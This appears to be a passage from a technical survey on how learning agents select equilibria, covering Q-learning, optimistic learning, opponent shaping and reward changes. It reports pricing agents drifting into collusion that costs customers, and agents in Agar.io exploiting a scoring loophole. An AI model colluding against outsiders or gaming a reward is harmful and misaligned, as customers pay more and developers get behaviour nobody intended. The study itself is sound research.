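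Researchers disagree about what keeps these prices high. Some think the sellers are at a collusive equilibrium because each has learned that the other will punish a price cut. Others think the sellers have explored too little to discover that undercutting is profitable. Several researchers have found that simulated sellers with no memory also settle on high prices, even though they cannot remember past prices and so cannot punish a price cut. This supports the second view, at least for those sellers.

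For example, two memoryless Q-learners that count only the current round's payoff can keep cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose both estimate the value of cooperation at 3 and defection at 1. They cooperate and earn 3, which confirms the first estimate, and they never update the second because they never defect. If one defects as an experiment, it earns 5, but with a step size of 0.1 its estimate for defection rises only from 1 to 1.4. The agent needs seven such experiments before its estimate for defection exceeds its estimate for cooperation.

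Xu and Zhao prove that in a class of games that includes the prisoner's dilemma and simple price competition, memoryless Q-learners can stay at any common price once exploration stops. But if they keep exploring at a constant rate, only the competitive outcome is stochastically stable as that rate goes to zero. Unlike the ten hunters of the earlier sections, who needed several simultaneous mistakes to leave an equilibrium, Q-learners can leave a collusive state through a series of single experiments, because their estimates store the result of each one.

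Sellers that learn can take an extremely long time to reach the competitive price. When they undercut each other, their estimates of the profit from low prices fall, but later experiments with those prices can raise the estimates again. Progress towards competition resembles a random walk, and the time it takes grows faster than exponentially as sellers become more patient. In simulations, sellers reached the competitive price in a manageable time if at least one of them did not explore unprofitable prices.

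*Reinforcement learning in a prisoner's dilemma* (Dolgopolov, 2024) also studies learners without memory, in the limit as they stop experimenting after exploring enough. Dolgopolov derives a formula for whether they learn to cooperate or defect, based on the learning rate and the payoffs. Xu and Zhao's result does not imply that every memoryless learner ends up competing, because it is for agents that explore all actions at a fixed rate regardless of what they have learned.

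A high price is therefore weak evidence that sellers punish undercutting. A better test, the check from the first section, is to freeze one seller's policy and see whether the other learns to gain by undercutting it. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) reports no evidence of credible threats between pairs of pretrained pricing policies, and suggests that realistic collusion may not depend on such threats.

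### Learners with one round of memory

*Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (Meylahn and Schäfer, 2026) shows that cooperation can last even if exploration never stops. The Q-learners play a repeated prisoner's dilemma and remember only the last round. Two grim-trigger players who keep exploring soon end up defecting, because neither forgives an accidental defection. The cooperation that survives uses win-stay, lose-shift, in which a player cooperates if both did the same thing last round and defects otherwise. After one accidental defection, both players defect once and then return to cooperation.

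This punishment is too mild to sustain cooperation when the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0. A defector gains 2 immediately and loses 2 one round later, so defecting is worthwhile for any agent that values the future even slightly less than the present. If the payoff for mutual cooperation were 4 instead of 3, the gain would be 1 and the later loss 3, and cooperation would be an equilibrium whenever the discount factor d is at least 1/3.

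Meylahn and Schäfer predict which equilibrium agents will spend more time in by comparing how much worse the second-best action is than the best one, taking the situation in each equilibrium where this gap is smallest. With negligible exploration, the gap in the modified game is 3d − 1 under win-stay, lose-shift and 1 under defection, so agents should spend more time cooperating than defecting when d is above 2/3. By their formula, this threshold rises to about 0.85 if agents choose at random 10% of the time, and no value of d is high enough if they do so 20% of the time.

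The formula is a heuristic, but it scored between 0.85 and 0.95 in simulations of 13,680 parameter combinations, each with runs of 200 million rounds. A perfect score is 1, and always predicting the same outcome earns at most 0.5. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) similarly found that agents trained against themselves cooperated more often when exploration and step sizes were small, and never at an exploration rate of 20%.

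Possnig (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning and Collusion*, finds that whether sellers in a repeated quantity game learn the competitive equilibrium also depends on the information they condition on, such as last period's price. He derives this from a more general result that the long-run policies of a class of learning algorithms correspond to equilibria that are stable points of a differential equation.

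### Why the worst-off agent can decide

*How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (Wang and Wu, 2026) studies agents that test their beliefs about each other. The agents learn over long stretches of play called epochs.

1. Each agent has a belief about how the others act in every situation, and plays a slightly randomised best response to it.
2. All agents keep their behaviour fixed for an epoch and record what they observe of the others' actions, possibly with noise.
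3. At the end of the epoch, each agent tests its belief with some fixed probability. If the record contradicts the belief, the agent draws a new one at random.
4. If the belief passes, the agent usually keeps it, but still draws a new one with probability ξ^f(V). Here V is the long-run payoff the agent expects, f is an increasing function chosen by the designer, and ξ is a small number.

Agents with higher payoffs therefore explore less, like Bergin and Lipman's contented agents. Wang and Wu prove that as ξ goes to zero, the agents spend almost all epochs in the approximate Nash equilibria where the lowest f(V) is as high as possible. If all agents have the same f, these are the equilibria that are best for the worst-off agent.

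For example, suppose f(V) = V, and one equilibrium gives two agents payoffs of 6 and 2 while another gives them 3 each. With ξ = 0.1, the agent that gets 2 explores after 1% of the tests it passes. In the second equilibrium, each agent explores after only 0.1%. An exploring agent can draw a belief that changes its behaviour so much that everyone's beliefs become wrong. All the agents then reject those beliefs when they test them, and the new beliefs they draw can lead to any equilibrium. One agent with a low payoff is enough to start this, so the first equilibrium breaks down about five times as often as the second. The ratio grows without limit as ξ shrinks.

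The rooted trees used earlier give the general result. All arrows out of a given equilibrium have the same resistance, which is the lowest f(V) at that equilibrium. Each tree has an arrow out of every equilibrium except its root, so the tree with the lowest total resistance is the one whose root has the highest resistance to leaving.

Marden, Young and Pao's rule favours the highest total payoff, because all of their agents must become content before the group can settle. Wang and Wu's agents can enter any equilibrium about equally easily, so selection depends on how soon the first agent leaves. In the running game, Wang and Wu's rule selects stag, where the worst-off hunter gets 4 rather than the 3 from hare, even though hare is risk-dominant.

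The designer can shift the outcome in an agent's favor by giving it a function that assigns lower values to the same payoffs. If the first agent in the example used f(V) = V/3, its values would be 2 in the first equilibrium and 1 in the second. These would be the lowest values in each equilibrium, so the process would select the first, where that agent's payoff is 6.

### From longer memory to collusion

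Wang and Wu then apply the result to repeated games in which all agents remember the same last few rounds. Lengthening this shared memory never lowers the selected minimum if the learning settings stay the same. The proof is that agents with a longer memory can ignore the oldest round and play any equilibrium that was available before, so the best available minimum cannot fall.

In repeated quantity competition, this selection rule leads to collusion. In the two-seller example, the sellers can in effect agree to sell 3 units each and respond to any departure by selling 4 each for a few rounds. A seller that departs immediately gains 2 in profit, but each round of punishment reduces its profit by 2. Two rounds of punishment are therefore enough to deter patient sellers, provided they can remember two rounds and observe quantities accurately.

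Selling 4 units in every round is still an equilibrium, but it gives the worst-off seller less, so the learning process does not select it. Wang and Wu prove that with enough patience, memory and accuracy, and suitable learning settings, every stochastically stable outcome pays the worst-off firm more than the lowest competitive profit. The theorem also requires that some combination of quantities gives every firm more profit than competition does. If the firms are identical and can maximise their joint profit by producing equal amounts, their profits can come arbitrarily close to monopoly profits.

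This result applies to a particular design and does not show that pricing software in use today will collude. The agents need a model of the game, and they must coordinate their epochs and restarts. The number of situations also grows quickly with memory. If two sellers can each choose among ten quantities, there are 100 possible records of one round and a million of three. The theorem describes the limit of very rare exploration and gives no bound on how long the agents take to get there.

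### When cooperation harms outsiders

In the two-seller example, collusion raises each seller's profit from 16 to 18. Customers buy 6 units instead of 8, and the price rises from 4 to 6. Their surplus, the difference between what the units are worth to them and what they pay, falls from 32 to 18, a loss of 14 compared with the sellers' combined gain of 4.

The learning rule responds only to the payoffs of the agents that are learning, so it treats collusion among sellers the same way as a stag hunt in which cooperation harms nobody. Patience, accurate observation, longer memory and less exploration by satisfied agents can all help sellers collude as well as help a team cooperate. The same concern applies to language models that set prices.

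A developer therefore has to decide whose payoffs should count before choosing a rule that selects cooperation. The best equilibrium for the group may be a good target when agents share a task, but for competing sellers the better target may be an equilibrium that is worse for all of them. Some design choices favour that outcome. For example, Xu and Zhao show that memoryless sellers cannot remain at collusive prices if they update their estimates for all prices at once, including those they did not charge.

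The harm from collusion depends on how long it lasts as well as how high prices go. Meylahn and Schäfer propose measuring the share of time that algorithms spend charging high prices, since customers can lose a great deal even if the algorithms never settle permanently.

Adding a representative for customers might not protect them. Wang and Wu's theorem assumes that every agent can upset the others' beliefs by changing its own behaviour, which gives a dissatisfied agent its influence. Customers who can only accept the going price lack this influence, however badly they do.

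## Can the training algorithm lead agents to the cooperative equilibrium?

When agents share a task, the developer usually wants the equilibrium that is best for the group. The rules described earlier that select this equilibrium in the long run can take far longer to reach it than a training run lasts. Developers more often start from ordinary reinforcement learning and change how the agents value their actions or respond to each other's learning.

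### The climbing game

Agents that learn separately can miss the best outcome even if they all receive the same reward. *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) showed this with the climbing game. Two agents each choose A, B or C, and both receive the amount in the table.

| | Second plays A | Second plays B | Second plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
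| First plays A | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| First plays B | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| First plays C | 0 | 6 | 5 |

(A, A) and (B, B) are both strict equilibria, and a planner who controlled both agents would choose (A, A). But early in training, each agent's partner chooses roughly at random, so an action's expected payoff is close to its average payoff over the partner's three actions.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
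| First agent's average | −6.3 | −7.7 | 3.7 |
| Second agent's average | −6.3 | −5.7 | 1.7 |

Both agents therefore shift to C. (C, C) is not an equilibrium, because the second agent can raise the reward from 5 to 6 by switching to B. The first agent can then raise it to 7 by switching to B as well. Claus and Boutilier's Q-learners took this route and stayed at (B, B). To reach 11 from there, both agents would have to switch to A together, since an agent that tries A alone lowers the reward to −30.

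This problem is known as relative overgeneralisation. *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes it as agents settling into a worse equilibrium because its actions earn more on average against arbitrary partner actions. The running game has this problem, since stag earns 2 against a random partner and hare earns 3.

In Claus and Boutilier's simulations of a penalty game, agents reached one of the best equilibria less often as the penalty grew. Both agents get 10 if they match on either of two outer actions, 2 if they both choose the middle action, and a penalty k if they choose different outer actions. Every other combination gives 0. Against a random partner, an outer action averages (10 + k)/3 and the middle action 2/3, so the middle action has the higher average payoff once k is below −8.

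Giving agents more information does not solve the problem by itself. Claus and Boutilier also tested agents that saw each other's actions and kept a separate estimate for every combination. These agents learned that (A, A) was worth 11, but they still weighted each combination's value by how often the partner had chosen its action in that combination. The result was much the same as with the simple average.

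In the climbing game, reaching (A, A) is harder than staying there. If both agents already rate A highest and take a random action with probability ε, A remains the best choice for both as long as ε is below about 0.52. A remedy therefore only has to correct the agents' early estimates of the actions' values.

### Learning less from bad results

A simple correction is optimistic Q-learning, also called distributed Q-learning, in which each agent remembers the highest reward each action has earned and ignores anything lower. In the climbing game, both agents eventually value A at 11 and B at 7, while the first values C at 6 and the second values it at 5. Both then choose A.

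Hysteretic Q-learning is less extreme than fully optimistic learning. As *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains, the agent uses one step size when a result is better than its estimate and a smaller one when the result is worse. The method becomes ordinary Q-learning if the two step sizes are equal, and fully optimistic learning if the larger is 1 and the smaller is 0.

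Suppose a hunter's partner chooses stag with probability q, and let h be the smaller step size divided by the larger. With small steps, the hunter's estimate Q for stag settles where the upward and downward adjustments balance:

q(4 − Q) = h(1 − q)Q, so Q = 4q/(q + h(1 − q)).

Hare always pays 3, so its estimate stays at 3. Stag has the higher estimate when q is above 3h/(1 + 3h).

| Ratio of step sizes h | Probability of stag needed |
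|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary Q-learning) | 0.75 |
| 1/3 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.23 |

When h is below 1/3, two hunters who start by choosing at random both learn to prefer stag. For the climbing game, the same calculation gives a lower threshold of 1/7 because the penalties are larger.

*Lenient Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes lenient learners, which ignore most low rewards at first and fewer later on, until they are learning ordinary averages. Leniency decreases because a low reward early in training probably comes from the partner's exploration, while a later one is more likely to reflect the action itself.

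### Pareto Actor-Critic

*Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Christianos, Papoudakis and Albrecht, 2022) applies optimism to neural networks. During training, each agent has a critic, a network that estimates the value of every combination of actions. The agent uses these estimates to rate each of its own actions as if its partners would respond in the way that is best for that agent. In the running game, stag is rated 4 and hare 3, regardless of how the partner currently behaves. After training, each agent acts on its own observations and no longer needs the critic.

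The method is for no-conflict games, in which the outcome that is best for one agent is best for all. Christianos and colleagues tested it on all 21 structurally distinct two-by-two games of this type, and it reached the best equilibrium in every game with all five random seeds. Fifteen of those games have only one equilibrium, so only the other six test whether the method can select the best one. Two standard algorithms did not consistently reach the best equilibrium in three games, all similar to the stag hunt.

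Pareto Actor-Critic was also compared with seven other algorithms on larger tasks. In one, two agents on a grid must collect food together, and they get a reward of 1 if they succeed and −0.6 if an attempt fails. Only Pareto Actor-Critic and a variant that needs less computation earned clearly more than zero. In another, two agents must push a boulder together and lose reward if one pushes alone. Pareto Actor-Critic earned negative returns for the first half of training because its agents kept attempting the joint push, but it ended with the highest returns.

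The main drawback is that the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of agents. The variant that needs less computation adds up values for pairs of agents instead. It ran on combat tasks with seven and nine agents, though these tasks did not penalize failed cooperation in the same way. In a three-agent climbing game, it settled on a worse equilibrium, probably because values for pairs cannot represent a reward that requires all three agents.

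### Optimism as risk-seeking

Most of these methods began as rules of thumb, but in *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) derive a form of optimism from the entropic formula that Mohammadi and colleagues used for attitudes to risk. Their agent evaluates its situation as if behaviour could be better than it currently is, but subtracts a penalty that grows with the difference between the imagined and actual behaviour. The best trade-off between the imagined improvement and the penalty gives exactly the entropic value.

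For example, a hunter with β = 1 whose partner chooses stag half the time does best to imagine a partner who chooses stag 98% of the time, which would make stag worth 3.93. Subtracting the penalty of 0.60 for imagining this gives the earlier value of 3.33. A smaller β makes the penalty steeper.

Zhang and colleagues tested their method on a small grid where the best position for two agents was next to positions with a penalty of 10. Ordinary learning mostly led the agents to a safer but worse position, while the optimistic version led them to the best one. The gain was much smaller on a task where two agents balance a ball on a table. The optimistic version averaged 169.2 over ten seeds, compared with 167.9 for hysteretic learning and 167.1 for ordinary Q-learning. These differences are no larger than the typical variation between seeds, though the results from ordinary Q-learning varied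 more, with a standard deviation of 4.1 compared with 1.6.

### When optimism fails

Optimism works if bad results come from the partner's exploration, but if the reward is random, an optimistic agent can overvalue an action that sometimes gives a high reward by luck. Suppose a hare gives a reward of 0 or 6 with equal probability, so its average is still 3. A fully optimistic hunter values hare at 6 and stag at 4, and hunts hare. A hysteretic hunter values hare at 6/(1 + h). With h below 1/2, this is more than 4, so the hunter prefers hare even if its partner always hunts stag, and the equilibrium that optimism was meant to select no longer exists for these learners. *Lenient Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that hysteretic learners do well in deterministic environments but tend to do worse when rewards are random. Zhang and colleagues avoid part of the problem by assuming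 that each combination of actions always leads to the same next state.

Neural networks add errors of their own. According to *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (2023), deep Q-learning already tends to overestimate values, and optimistic updates can make this worse. Christianos and colleagues had the same problem when their critic relied on its own predictions after a single step, and reduced it by using several steps of actual rewards before each prediction. *Optimistic ε-Greedy Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses optimistic estimates to guide exploration, so agents try promising combinations more often.

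Optimistic agents can also fail to coordinate when several equilibria are equally good. In the penalty game, fully optimistic agents value both outer actions at 10 and have no reason to choose the same one. Claus and Boutilier got better results by weighting each action's best-case value by the probability that the partner would take the action needed to achieve it. With that change, their agents reached one of the best equilibria in every run.

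Expecting the best from a partner is a mistake if interests conflict. In Chicken, each driver would expect the other to swerve, so both would stay on course. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, each player would expect the other to cooperate and would then defect, because defecting against a cooperator gives a higher payoff than cooperating with one.

A different problem arises when one agent can do the work for both. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (Qu, Lanzetti and colleagues, 2026) studies tasks with a shared reward and a private cost of effort, where ordinary training often leads one agent to free-ride on the other. It recommends training each agent against plausible ways its partner might let it down, which is the opposite of optimism. It proves that, in symmetric two-player games of this type, for any chosen level of free-riding, enough caution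 rules out equilibria that exceed it.

Caution helps when one agent's contribution can replace another's, because an unreliable partner then makes an agent's own effort more valuable. In a stag hunt, an unreliable partner makes the effort of hunting stag worthless, so cautious agents hunt hare. A developer therefore needs to know which situation the agents face before choosing between optimism and caution.

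### LOLA and the extra term

The methods so far change how an agent values its actions, but they don't account for its partner also learning. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) points out that treating other agents as part of the environment is correct if their behaviour is fixed, but not if all the agents are learning at once. Opponent shaping trains an agent to account for how its behaviour changes what the others learn.

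*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017) introduced the method known as LOLA. Let x and y be the policy parameters of the two agents, and V₁ and V₂ their expected rewards. The first agent assumes that the second is a naive learner, one that follows its ordinary policy gradient. After a step of size η, the second agent's parameter will have changed by

Δy = η × ∂V₂/∂y.

LOLA tries to maximise the first agent's reward after that step, V₁(x, y + Δy), which is approximately V₁ + Δy × ∂V₁/∂y. The first agent can affect this directly through V₁, and indirectly because Δy depends on x. LOLA therefore updates x in the direction

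∂V₁/∂x + η × (∂²V₂/∂x∂y) × (∂V₁/∂y).

The first part is the ordinary policy gradient. The extra term multiplies how much x changes the direction of the partner's learning by how much the partner's behaviour matters to the first agent. (A full derivative would also include the effect of x on ∂V₁/∂y, which LOLA leaves out.)

In the running game, let p and q be the two hunters' probabilities of choosing stag. The partner's slope is 4p − 3, which rises by 4 for each unit of p, and the first hunter's reward rises by 4p for each unit of q. The first hunter's update direction is therefore

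4q − 3 + 16ηp.

LOLA's extra term always favours stag, because when one hunter chooses stag more often, its partner learns to do the same. If both hunters use LOLA with η = 0.05, the boundary between the basins moves from p + q = 3/2 to p + q = 5/4, and the basin of stag grows from 12.5% to 28% of the square.

In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma used earlier, with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, the extra term is zero. Cooperating always lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 3, so neither player can change the other's incentive to defect. Repeating the game lets a player change that incentive through how it responds to its partner's moves. Suppose the first player cooperates with probability m after its partner cooperates and always defects after its partner defects. With a continuation probability of 0.9, cooperating lowers the partner's payoff by 1 now and raises its expected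 payoff next round by 0.9 × 3m. The partner learns to cooperate if m is above 0.37, so the first player has a reason to raise m.

According to *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022), LOLA agents learned to reciprocate by playing tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma when their policies were simple tables of probabilities.

### From LOLA to Advantage Alignment

LOLA can move agents away from the game's equilibria, because its extra term may not be zero there. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) describes a game with a line of equilibria, none of which LOLA preserves. Each agent pushes ahead because it expects the other to adjust, but neither adjusts. The paper's method, SOS, mixes LOLA with a more stable rule under which each agent anticipates its partner's next step without trying to influence it.

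Later methods addressed other weaknesses. According to *LOQA* (2024), COLA addresses an inconsistency in LOLA, where each agent treats its partner as naive even when the partner also uses LOLA. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* presents POLA, whose idealised update does not depend on how the programmer represents the policy. Ordinary policy gradient updates do depend on it, which is why using the logistic curve moved the boundary of stag's basin.

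*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) lists three further problems with LOLA. It needs the partner's learning rule, it uses second derivatives that are very noisy when estimated from samples, and it looks only one update ahead. M-FOS avoids these problems by treating the partner's whole course of learning as one long task. The shaping agent observes how its behaviour changes the partner from one update to the next, and learns to maximise its reward over many updates. Learning-aware policy gradients similarly apply a policy gradient to histories that span many of the partner's updates.

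LOQA takes a shortcut. It assumes that the partner chooses actions with higher estimated values more often, so an agent can influence the partner's behaviour by changing what those actions are worth. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024) simplifies this further. An action's advantage is how much better its result is than the agent's average. To its own advantage in the current round, the agent adds

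weight × (its own past advantages, discounted) × (the other agent's current advantage).

The added term favours actions that help the other agent if the interaction has gone well for the agent so far, and actions that hurt the other agent if it has gone badly.

For example, in the repeated prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs, we can measure advantages against random play and count only immediate payoffs. If both players just cooperated, each got 3 instead of the average 2, so each had an advantage of 1. Cooperating again has an advantage of −0.5 for the player and 1.5 for its partner, so the player prefers it if the weight is above 1/3. If the player just cooperated while its partner defected, its advantage was −2, and the added term favours defection. The rule therefore produces something like tit-for-tat without any second derivatives.

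This makes it practical for larger problems. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes a version built into PPO, a standard policy gradient method. It handles more than two agents, continuous actions and agents that see only part of the situation. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) uses Advantage Alignment to train language models, aiming for strategies that cooperate but are hard to exploit. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* also applies shaping to language models, using M-FOS's approach.

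### Does shaping enlarge the cooperative basin?

Most tests of these methods report only final rewards, so it is hard to tell whether shaping moved a run into a different basin. Shcherbinin and colleagues measured the basins directly. They used Meta-MAPG, an earlier algorithm that looks several updates ahead and adds two corrections to the ordinary policy gradient. The own-learning correction accounts for how an agent's current policy affects its own later updates, and the peer-learning one accounts for how it affects the other agents' updates.

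In the stag hunt, Meta-MAPG raised the share of the 441 starting points that led to cooperation from 27.0% to 42.6%. At 72 points, Meta-MAPG succeeded in at least half of its runs while policy gradient succeeded in fewer than half, and the reverse was not true at any point. The gains were concentrated near the old boundary, where a small change of direction can move a run across it.

They then switched each correction on and off in 100 runs of each game.

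| Method | Cooperative in stag hunt | Cooperative in repeated prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | 27% | 8% |
| With own-learning correction only | 27% | 8% |
| With peer-learning correction only | 42% | 32% |
| With both | 42% | 37% |

The peer-learning correction accounts for all of the gain in the stag hunt and nearly all of it in the prisoner's dilemma, where the difference between 32% and 37% could easily be due to chance. Larger updates do not explain the result, because policy gradient still succeeded from only 27.2% of starting points when Shcherbinin and colleagues raised its learning rate to match the size of Meta-MAPG's early updates. Strengthening the correction raised the cooperative share to as much as 62.8%.

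In their theory, the own-learning correction vanishes at an equilibrium because no agent can gain by changing its own policy slightly. The peer-learning correction generally doesn't vanish, and it can enlarge the region from which learning is guaranteed to reach the equilibrium. It does so only if it points towards the desired equilibrium, which it mostly did in the stag hunt but may not in other games.

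Leaving the correction on also shifts the point where learning stops, so the agents may settle near an equilibrium of the original game rather than at it. Shcherbinin and colleagues therefore propose switching the correction off once the agents are in the right basin. They prove that ordinary policy gradient then converges to the original equilibrium, provided the agents are close enough to it and stay there. In 80 runs of the stag hunt, 42.5% were cooperative with this schedule and 41.25% with the correction left on. Switching it off didn't reduce cooperation, but the experiment doesn't show that doing so was necessary.

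The results with neural networks were much weaker. Of the five environments, only a cooking task in which two agents must pass ingredients to each other showed any sign of a benefit. The average score there was 4.77 with the peer-learning correction and 3.10 without any correction. But one of the 25 runs scored 117, which accounts for almost all of the 4.77, and the median was zero for every method. Turning the correction off at a fixed time produced no successful runs. In the neural version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, every method ended in defection. So there is good evidence that shaping enlarges basins in small games with known payoffs, but little evidence yet that it does so in large networks.

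### Exploitation and mutual shaping

A shaping agent maximises its own reward, which may not require full cooperation. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma above, a naive partner learns to cooperate if the shaper reciprocates more than 37% of the time. A shaper that reciprocates 40% of the time earns 3.6 per round, while its partner earns 1.2. Under mutual cooperation, each would earn 3. The partner still cooperates because the alternative would earn it only 1.

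If both players adopt this 40% strategy, cooperation soon dies out and each earns 1, whereas two tit-for-tat players can keep cooperating. The outcome between shapers therefore depends on whether they learn to reciprocate fully, as the LOLA agents did, or as little as possible.

Shaping by everyone can be worse still if the agents want different equilibria. Take Chicken with payoffs of 7 and 2 when one driver stays on course, 6 each when both leave the road, and 0 each when they crash. Let p and q now be the probabilities that the first and second driver stay on course. The first driver's LOLA update follows

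1 − 3q + η(12 + 9p).

The extra term always favours staying on course, because staying on course teaches the other driver to leave the road. Against a naive partner, a driver with a step size η above 1/6 learns to stay on course every time, and gets 7 while the partner gets 2. If both drivers use a step size this large, both learn to stay on course from any starting point. They crash and get nothing, although a crash is not an equilibrium of the game.

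A developer who trains a whole team can limit these risks by using shaping only where the agents agree on the best outcome and checking afterwards that no agent gains by changing only its own policy. Agents from different developers are harder to protect. A naive agent may be exploited, which gives its developer a reason to add shaping too. The results then depend on what each agent assumes about the others.

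Successful shaping can also harm outsiders. If it teaches the two sellers in the earlier example to reciprocate, their customers will pay more.

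## Can changed rewards or binding agreements make cooperation the likely outcome?

A developer can change the rewards instead of the learning algorithm, or let the agents make agreements that change the rewards. In a stag hunt, fairly small changes are enough to make cooperation the likely outcome, and some can be temporary.

### How large a bonus?

Suppose each hunter gets a bonus b for hunting stag, whatever the other does. Stag then yields 4 + b if the partner also hunts stag and b if the partner hunts hare, while hare still yields 3. Against a partner who is equally likely to do either, stag yields 2 + b on average, which is more than 3 if b is above 1, so a bonus above 1 makes stag risk-dominant. If b is above 3, stag beats hare even when the partner hunts hare, so it is the best choice whatever the partner does.

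With a bonus b for hunting stag, stag is worthwhile if the partner hunts it with probability above (3 − b)/4. Untrained agents choose roughly at random, so a bonus slightly above 1 is enough to start them moving towards stag. Agents that have settled on hare almost never see a partner hunt stag, so they need a bonus above 3. Giving the bonus to only one of the two is enough, because once that agent hunts stag, the other's best response is stag too.

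The developer can end the bonus once the hunters are in stag's basin, provided they explore little enough to stay there. With the policy-gradient boundary of p + q = 3/2, they drift back to hare if the bonus ends when each hunts stag with probability 0.7. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, a bonus above 1 makes cooperation the best choice, but the developer has to keep the bonus in place because cooperation is not an equilibrium without it.

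A bonus b that hunters receive only when both hunt stag is weaker. It makes stag risk-dominant only when b is above 2, and no bonus of this kind makes it worthwhile to hunt stag alone.

### Temporary bonuses in groups of people

Brandts and Cooper (2004), in *A Change Would Do You Good*, tested bonuses for joint success in 58 groups of four students, who played a minimum-effort game as employees of a firm. In each of 30 rounds, an employee chose an effort of 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 and earned

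200 − 5 × (own effort) + B × (lowest effort in the firm).

The bonus rate B was 6 for the first ten rounds. An employee who raised their effort from 0 to 10 gained 10 if the other three did the same and lost 50 otherwise. If the others decided independently, the employee had to be about 94% sure that each of them would raise their effort to expect to break even. By round ten, the lowest effort was 0 in 45 of the firms.

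The experimenters then raised B to 8, 10 or 14 in 48 firms, which lowered the confidence needed to 85%, 79% or 71%. Before the raise, 38 of these firms had a lowest effort of 0. Ten rounds later, all four employees were choosing the full effort of 40 in 15 of the 38, while 11 still had a lowest effort of 0. Firms without a raise did not improve. Larger raises worked no better than small ones. Among the 38 firms, 7 of the 24 with B raised to 14 reached full effort, compared with 8 of the 14 with B raised to 8 or 10.

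For the last ten rounds, the experimenters cut the rate in 19 of the firms that had been getting 14. In ten of those 19, the lowest effort nine rounds after the cut was the same as just before it. Eight firms had a lowest effort above 0 when their rate was cut all the way back to 6, and four of these eight kept or regained that level.

Brandts and Cooper conclude that the raise worked mainly as a signal for everyone to try again at the same time. A few employees sharply increased their effort and the others followed. The learning models they tried did not reproduce this, because simulated employees who ignored the raise at first led the rest to reduce their effort again. Reinforcement learners that respond only to their own rewards probably resemble the simulated employees more than the students, so the size of a bonus should matter more for these learners.

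A temporary incentive may also achieve less in larger groups, since high effort in Van Huyck and colleagues' larger groups collapsed soon after the cost of effort returned.

### Training on altered rewards

Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*, describe a four-step method that temporarily changes the rewards when nobody knows which change would help. In one of their stag hunts, each agent gets 4 if both hunt stag and 1 if both hunt hare, but if only one hunts stag, it loses 100 and the other gets 3. By their bound, policy gradient starting from a random point has at most a 2% chance of learning to hunt stag together.

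1. Draw N reward functions at random.
2. Train a pair of agents on each.
3. Test every pair on the original rewards and keep the one that does best.
4. Train that pair further on the original rewards.

The fourth step corresponds to withdrawing a bonus. For any two-action stag hunt, if the random payoffs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the probability that at least one pair finds stag in N draws is at least 1 − 0.6^N. With ten draws, that probability is more than 99%, however large the original penalty is.

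The method also found better strategies in games with longer episodes. In a version of the online game Agar.io, two players control cells that grow by eating smaller ones. Agents trained with the method averaged 8.9 points, compared with 3.3 for a population of pairs trained on the original rewards and 3.2 for a method that rewards exploration. Each figure comes from three random seeds.

Part of that score came from a loophole. In this version, a player earned points for eating the other's mass, and the other lost no points by being eaten. The agents learned to take turns feeding themselves to each other, which they could do forever. The best pair combined this with hunting together. A developer who selects agents by their score can therefore get high-scoring behaviour that nobody intended. The method also requires control of all the agents during training.

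### Caring about the partner's reward

Another change is to make each agent value its partner's payoff as well as its own. If the partner's payoff has weight a, the running game becomes:

| | Other plays stag | Other plays hare |
|---|---|---|
| Play stag | 4 + 4a | 3a |
| Play hare | 3 | 3 + 3a |

Against a partner who is equally likely to hunt stag or hare, stag is worth (4 + 7a)/2 and hare is worth (6 + 3a)/2, so stag is risk-dominant when a is above 1/2. More generally, stag is the better choice when the partner hunts stag with probability above 3/(4 + 4a), which is 3/8 when a = 1. This threshold stays above zero however large a is, because hunting stag alone does nothing for a partner who hunts hare. Prosocial rewards can therefore steer new agents towards stag, but they cannot move two hunters who have fully settled on hare.

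Even one prosocial agent makes a large difference. With policy gradient that adjusts the probabilities directly, 12.5% of starting points lead to stag if both hunters are selfish, about 45% if one has a weight of 1, and 72% if both do. *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* reports a similar pattern in simulated two-player stag hunts, where one prosocial agent helped almost as much as two.

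The effect was less dependable in groups of five. When four agents each played only with a central one, making the central agent prosocial greatly improved the group's chances of cooperating. When everyone played with everyone, one prosocial agent had little influence. In a minimum-effort game, where extra effort helps nobody unless it raises the lowest effort in the group, coordination stayed poor even when all five agents were prosocial.

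Selfish partners can exploit a prosocial agent. In the prisoner's dilemma above, an agent with a weight of 1 cooperates even with a defector, so it gets 0 and the defector gets 4. A prosocial agent can also do badly with a partner that doesn't learn. If the partner hunts stag 40% of the time whatever happens, the prosocial hunter will hunt stag and earn 1.6 on average, when hunting hare would have earned it 3.

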